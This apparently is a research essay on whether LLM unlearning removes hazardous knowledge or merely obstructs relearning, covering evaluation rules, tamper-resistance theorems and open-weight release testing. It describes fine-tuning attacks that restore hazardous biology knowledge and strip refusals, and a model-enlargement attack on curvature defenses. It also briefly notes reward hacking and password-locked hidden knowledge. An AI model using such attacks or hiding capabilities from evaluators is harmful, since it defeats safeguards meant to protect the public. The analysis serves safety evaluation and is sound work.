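
Different rules for combining results can produce opposite rankings. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology, using 11 attacks that ranged from prompts to fine-tuning. They also gave each model an unlearning score, a weighted sum of what it forgot and what it lost:

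$$\frac{\text{fall in biology accuracy} - \text{fall in general ability}}{\text{original biology accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

For TAR, biology accuracy fell by 0.42 and general ability by 0.38, so the score was $(0.42 - 0.38)/0.45 \approx 0.09$. The table compares this score with the worst result under tampering. The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly.

| Method | Unlearning score | Biology accuracy after the most effective tampering attack |
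|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 71% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 57% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 36% |

Ranking the methods by weighted sum puts representation rerouting and ELM at the top, even though tampering restored nearly all of their models' biology knowledge. Ranking them by worst result favors TAR, whose models often couldn't write fluent text. Neither ranking identifies removal, because the attacks and benchmarks can't be used to distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that fails to learn.

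With better tests, the choice of rule for combining their scores would matter more. Suppose each test scores how closely a model matches the reference, from 0 to 1. A model obstructed for one task might score 1.0 on relearning speed, 0.9 on harmless tasks, 0.8 on retain-set training, 0.9 on compression and only 0.2 on recovery without training. If the pass mark were 0.7, the model would pass on its average score of 0.76, but it would fail on its worst score of 0.2 or on its harmonic mean of 0.53, which gives more weight to low scores.

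A weighted sum makes little sense here because it lets good results on other tests offset a clear recovery. If a test restores knowledge well beyond the reference level without supplying that knowledge, the weights held it, whatever the other results. Requiring a pass on every test avoids this problem, and so does using the worst score. With the same passing mark, both rules accept the same models, but the worst score also shows how badly a model failed.

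Requiring a model to pass every test will reject some models whose knowledge was actually removed. If such a model has a 5% chance of failing each of five independent tests by accident, it has about a 23% chance of failing at least one. Repeating a failed test with new random seeds would catch most of these accidental failures.

Similar tests add little to each other. Che and colleagues, for example, found that three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in the success of their 11 attacks. It would be better to pair a test that trains the model with one that doesn't.

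### What an obstructed model would need to pass

An obstructed model would pass every test in the table only if it relearned the forgotten material at the reference's speed and learned closely related harmless material normally. The knowledge would also have to not resurface when training on other data changed the weights or compression rounded them, and not be recoverable by methods that don't train the model.

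The last condition is probably the hardest to meet, because it requires hiding the knowledge as well as blocking the optimizer. SpecDef doesn't hide the knowledge. The password-protected model that Roger discussed could come closer to meeting the condition, so passing all the tests still doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed.

Ordinary unlearning is unlikely to satisfy all these conditions by accident. But if a developer turns each test into a training objective, training may produce a separate fix for each one. With only one extra term, Spotter defeated a test that had restored most of a forgotten class in other models.

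Training against a test can greatly weaken the evidence it provides. Suppose one in five candidate models has lost the knowledge. If those models pass the test 90% of the time and the others pass 10% of the time, about 69% of the models that pass will have lost the knowledge. If developers train against the test and the others then pass 80% of the time, only about 22% of the passing models will have lost it, barely more than the 20% among all candidates.

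*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) describes the same process across the field. Benchmarks that reward a model for failing to answer favor methods that block answers, so "better unlearning" comes to mean more reliable suppression. To limit this, developers could hold out at least one training-free test, using it neither to train models nor to select them, for the same reasons they would hold out attacks.

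### Removal by construction

The strongest grounds for believing in removal come from how a model was made. Yoon, Jun and No argue that the term "machine unlearning" should apply only to methods that make a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. One way to define this uses two small numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For every set $S$ of possible weights,

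$$\Pr[\theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

where $\theta'$ is the unlearned model and $\theta_R$ is the retrained one. The same must hold with the two models swapped.

Because $S$ can be any set, the definition covers every possible test. For example, $S$ could be the set of weights that relearn within 100 steps, or the set that recover after compression. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, if a retrained model has a 1% chance of failing a test, the unlearned model has at most about a 1.2% chance. This bound holds even for tests nobody has thought of yet, so a developer who proves that a model meets the definition doesn't need to optimize for any particular test.

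Retraining from scratch satisfies the definition exactly. A variant saves compute by splitting the training data among several models and retraining only those trained on the forget set, but it saves little if the forget set is spread across all of them. Filtering the data before pretraining gives similar assurance to retraining, as long as the filter catches everything. Distilling an unlearned model into fresh weights gives less assurance, because the teacher's outputs can pass on some of the knowledge.

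Adding noise to the weights limits how much information they can retain, but guaranteeing removal would take a lot of noise. Even with noise as large as the spread of the weights, each weight can retain up to half a bit about its old value. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so up to 5.5 million bits could survive, while the class labels of 500 forgotten images take up only about 1,700 bits. Noise may remove a great deal in practice, but this calculation can't show that it does.

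For large language models, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* finds that no existing method reliably achieves equivalence to retraining. Equivalence is also hard to define for hazardous knowledge, because the forget set has to be a definite list of documents and a topic like "dangerous biology" has no clear boundary. Even a perfectly retrained model might answer some of the dangerous questions by working out the answers from the remaining documents.

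## When is obstruction good enough?

Obstruction is good enough when the aim is to keep people from accidentally removing a model's safeguards, and it may deter attackers with little skill or money. It can't be relied on to stop a capable attacker, and it never supports a claim that knowledge has been removed from the weights. A rule that accepts models because they relearn slowly therefore has to state its aim.

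### The case for accepting obstruction

An obstructed model is a false positive for a researcher who treats slow relearning as a sign of removal. But many developers care more about what people can do with a model than about what its weights contain. If the aim is to make harmful fine-tuning take more time and compute, a model that takes ten times as long to relearn partly achieves it, whatever the reason for the delay.

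Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so resistance can only make the work laborious. This is true even of complete removal, because a model can always be taught the material from scratch. On this view, removal and obstruction both only delay someone trying to restore the material.

How much that time is worth depends on who is doing the fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a *safety regime*, in which nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard and the danger is accidental misuse, from a *security regime*, in which motivated attackers have varying skills and budgets. Qi and colleagues make much the same distinction between average-case safety and worst-case security.

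Users can weaken a model's safety training by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists among the risks of open models that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can have this effect. Someone who adapts a model to answer questions about tax law won't search through optimizers for one that breaks its safeguards, so an obstacle that works at ordinary settings could protect nearly all such users.

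Fine-tuning services are a similar case. The company trains the model on a customer's data and keeps the weights, so the customer can slip in harmful examples but can't rebuild the model. Nguyen and colleagues tested their method with this setting in mind by mixing harmful examples into mathematics problems.

The obstacle still has to suit the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. SpecDef hinders training on all data, so the tax-law user would probably end up with a broken model instead of an unsafe one. An obstacle aimed at harmful data can still leave the user with an unsafe model, because the data that cause accidents are usually harmless, like the hundred examples that largely undid RepNoise.

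### Rating a defense like a safe

For the security regime, Qi and colleagues compare defenses to residential safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can open it. They argue that developers should likewise state exactly which attacks a defense is meant to withstand and test it against those, or else test it against every kind of change to the weights. They add that a defense that makes attacks harder on average may have some value even if it does nothing in the worst case.

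Those costs are low at present. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, or roughly a cent per step. In outside tests, the best defenses applied after pretraining have lasted several hundred steps, which would cost a few dollars at that rate. Making relearning ten times slower would raise the cost to a few tens of dollars. Larger models cost more to train. Harmful data may also be harder to get than computing time, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier this is.

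The comparison with safes also makes the defense look stronger than it is. Resisting a burglar for fifteen minutes is useful because an alarm may bring the police, but someone with a copy of the weights can work undisturbed for months. Tse and colleagues warn that one team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for others to download, whereas a burglar has to open every safe separately. If the work costs $10,000 and a thousand people use the modified model, the cost per user is $10.

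How much obstruction helps also depends on how hard it is to get a substitute. If an equally capable open model is available without the obstacle, an attacker can use that one.

### A limit on security

Rosati and colleagues prove that a broad class of these defenses, those that slow training by raising the steepest curvature of the loss, can't secure a model against an attacker who knows the developer has used one. The attacker can restore fast training by making the model larger, and the resources this takes grow linearly with the model's size. In theory, strengthening the defense helps little, since squaring its strength only doubles the size the attacker needs.

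They applied SpecDef to every layer of a model with 360 million parameters and measured the resources needed to attack it. With a multiplier of 100,000, the attack needed a model about four times as large. With a multiplier of 10 million, it needed one about ten times as large, a somewhat faster rise than the theory predicts. Even then, a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, and memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, which fits on many gaming graphics cards. They had only enough computing power to test the attack on one altered layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the resources needed to attack a fully protected large model are uncertain. They expect such demands to deter attackers with few skills or resources, but not a state that wants weapons.

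The theorem has several assumptions:

- The training data have a bounded size when they enter the network, as word embeddings and image pixels normally do.
- The parts of the network between the weight matrices can't amplify signals much. Together with the first assumption, this leaves the weights as the only place where a defender can create unlimited curvature.
- The obstacle slows training on all data, not only on one subject.
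- The attacker has the weights, knows what kind of defense they contain and can afford the larger model.

The first two assumptions hold at least approximately for most current architectures. The last is reasonable for published weights but fails in the safety regime, so the theorem doesn't undermine using obstruction against accidents.

It is less clear whether the result covers methods that flatten the loss, such as the one Nguyen and colleagues proposed in November 2026. Rosati and colleagues write in their main text that any method that maximizes training time on unsafe data is open to their attack, but they say in an appendix that their framework does not rule out flat-region methods as a class. The appendix seems closer to what they proved, because their theorem is about making the steepest curvature arbitrarily large, while a flat region makes the slope small, usually only for some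 data.

Their experiments suggest that flatness is fragile. They took seven earlier defenses that had each kept accuracy on the biology questions below 60% for 510 steps, and sharpened the loss slightly. For six of the seven, accuracy then passed 60% within 200 steps on average. A higher learning rate had much the same effect in their main tests, so the weakness was not new. But it means two obstacles can cancel each other out. RepNoise alone held harmful answers to about 10% over some 2,600 steps at the lowest learning rate. After the researchers added a moderate amount of SpecDef, harmful answers passed 60% in about 40 steps.

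Nguyen and colleagues combine flat regions with steep ones, which none of the seven defenses was designed to do. The combination makes some sense, because steep directions force a low learning rate, as in the two-weight example. But if an attacker can remove the steep directions, a higher learning rate may be enough to cross the flat regions. Neither group tested this. The safest reading is that the theorem doesn't formally cover the newer method, but also gives no reason to trust it against an informed attacker.

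### What obstruction leaves in place

Obstruction leaves the knowledge in the model, even if nobody can overcome the obstacle. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent attacks that need no fine-tuning, such as prompts that get around a safeguard, or stop someone from training a new model on the protected model's answers. Obstruction is also not enough to keep some promises, such as an agreement to delete a person's home address from a model. The developer breaks that agreement by leaving the address in the model, even if nobody ever recovers it.

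Obstruction also preserves the model's existing behavior. Rosati and colleagues suggest this could help against reward hacking, since a model that resists further training would be slow to learn it. But if the model already hacks when the obstruction is added, the hacking would be harder to correct. They didn't test this, but a method that hinders training on all data should also hinder corrective training.

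A developer can partly avoid this problem by keeping an unaltered copy of the model, correcting that copy, and adding the obstacle again, which takes seconds with SpecDef. People who have only the published weights can't do this. A hospital that discovered dangerous errors in an open model's advice, for instance, might be unable to train them away. The developer would be in the same position if the obstacle had developed unnoticed during training, because there might be no recent copy without it.

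### How to word an acceptance rule

"The model must resist relearning for 1,000 steps" is a poor rule for any of these aims because it doesn't specify the kind of attack, the effort behind it, or the condition of the model afterward. The table gives more useful versions. Its numbers are only examples.

| | Preventing accidents | Raising the cost of misuse | Showing removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Fine-tuning on 20 common harmless datasets at default settings | Any change to the weights or the layers, by an outside team that knows how the defense works | Held-out-facts tests with well-tuned optimizers, and tests that don't train the model |
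| Budget | 5,000 steps per run | $50,000 of computing and four weeks of work | Enough for a reference model to learn the material |
| Held out | Five of the datasets and one training program | All of the team's attacks | One optimizer and one training-free test |
| Passing result | Safeguards weaken in at most 5% of runs, and the model learns the harmless tasks normally | No attack restores the hazardous ability while preserving 90% of general ability | No test recovers more than it does from the reference model |
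| Claim about content | None | None | These tests found no more of the forgotten knowledge than in the reference model |

The rule for accidents concerns a failure rate, so testing it takes many runs. If safeguards weakened in 5% of runs, a tester would have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 59 independent runs. A handful of successful runs is therefore very weak evidence of a low failure rate.

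The rule for misuse sets the budget in money and working time, not steps, because an attack can become more expensive without needing more steps, as in Rosati and colleagues' theorem. The rule should also include a date, because nobody can recall published weights and attacks on them may get cheaper. If the price of computing halved every year, an attack that cost $50,000 at release would cost $6,250 three years later.

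If a model relearns ten times as slowly as the reference model, that counts in its favor under the rule for misuse but is a warning sign of obstruction under the rule for removal. Averaging the results from the two rules into one safety score would hide this conflict.

Accepting obstruction as the goal doesn't eliminate the Goodhart effect either. Slow relearning in a test is a better proxy for obstruction than for removal, but the tested attacks are still a proxy for the ones that real users and attackers will carry out. A developer can still tailor an obstacle to the tested attacks, so the first two rules also need held-out attacks.

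### How developers decide on releases

OpenAI used a different kind of test before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the larger, 120-billion-parameter version to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

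Further training reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while largely preserving its abilities. The researchers then trained it to maximize its performance in cybersecurity and in biology, where it could use a web browser. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. The fine-tuned model was also only slightly more capable in biology than other open models, and these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

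This procedure puts little selection pressure on slow relearning because it measures the capability reached after a large training effort, which a delay of a few hundred steps would hardly change. The researchers also wanted the fine-tuning to succeed and could adjust their methods to the model, whereas a developer can tune a model to a fixed test. Part of the verdict also depended on what rival models could already do, which no change to gpt-oss's weights could affect.

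There is some pressure, however. If an obstacle had made the training fail, the final capability would have been low and the model would have looked safe. That evidently didn't happen with gpt-oss, since its refusals disappeared and many of its biology scores rose. But a developer that made low final capability a condition of release, and ran the test itself, would benefit from failed training. One remedy would be to count a run only if the same training methods can teach the model something harmless.

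In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has since stated that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires analyzing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

The framework by Tse and colleagues goes further, nearly making resistance a condition of release. This voluntary document from Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". Full release also requires the remaining risk to be broadly acceptable for both the original model and maliciously fine-tuned versions.

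Resistance matters in this framework because the remaining risk depends on whether safeguards survive further training. But the framework doesn't specify how many training steps or what budget they must withstand, and it leaves the risk threshold to an overall judgment. This makes it harder to optimize for a particular test, but also harder for outsiders to check the judgment. A numerical threshold would need an agreed test, and *TamperBench* cites the lack of one as a reason it is hard to tell what precautions a release requires.

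Tse and colleagues also report that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations and adversarial testing for openly licensed models that pose systemic risk. Such testing could include malicious fine-tuning, but they mention no required level of resistance in their summary.

Some developers also release models in stages. In 2026, Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, and Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes staged releases and safety testing. If the early partners can fine-tune the model, a staged release gives them time to try attacks the developer hasn't seen, while the developer can still withhold the weights.
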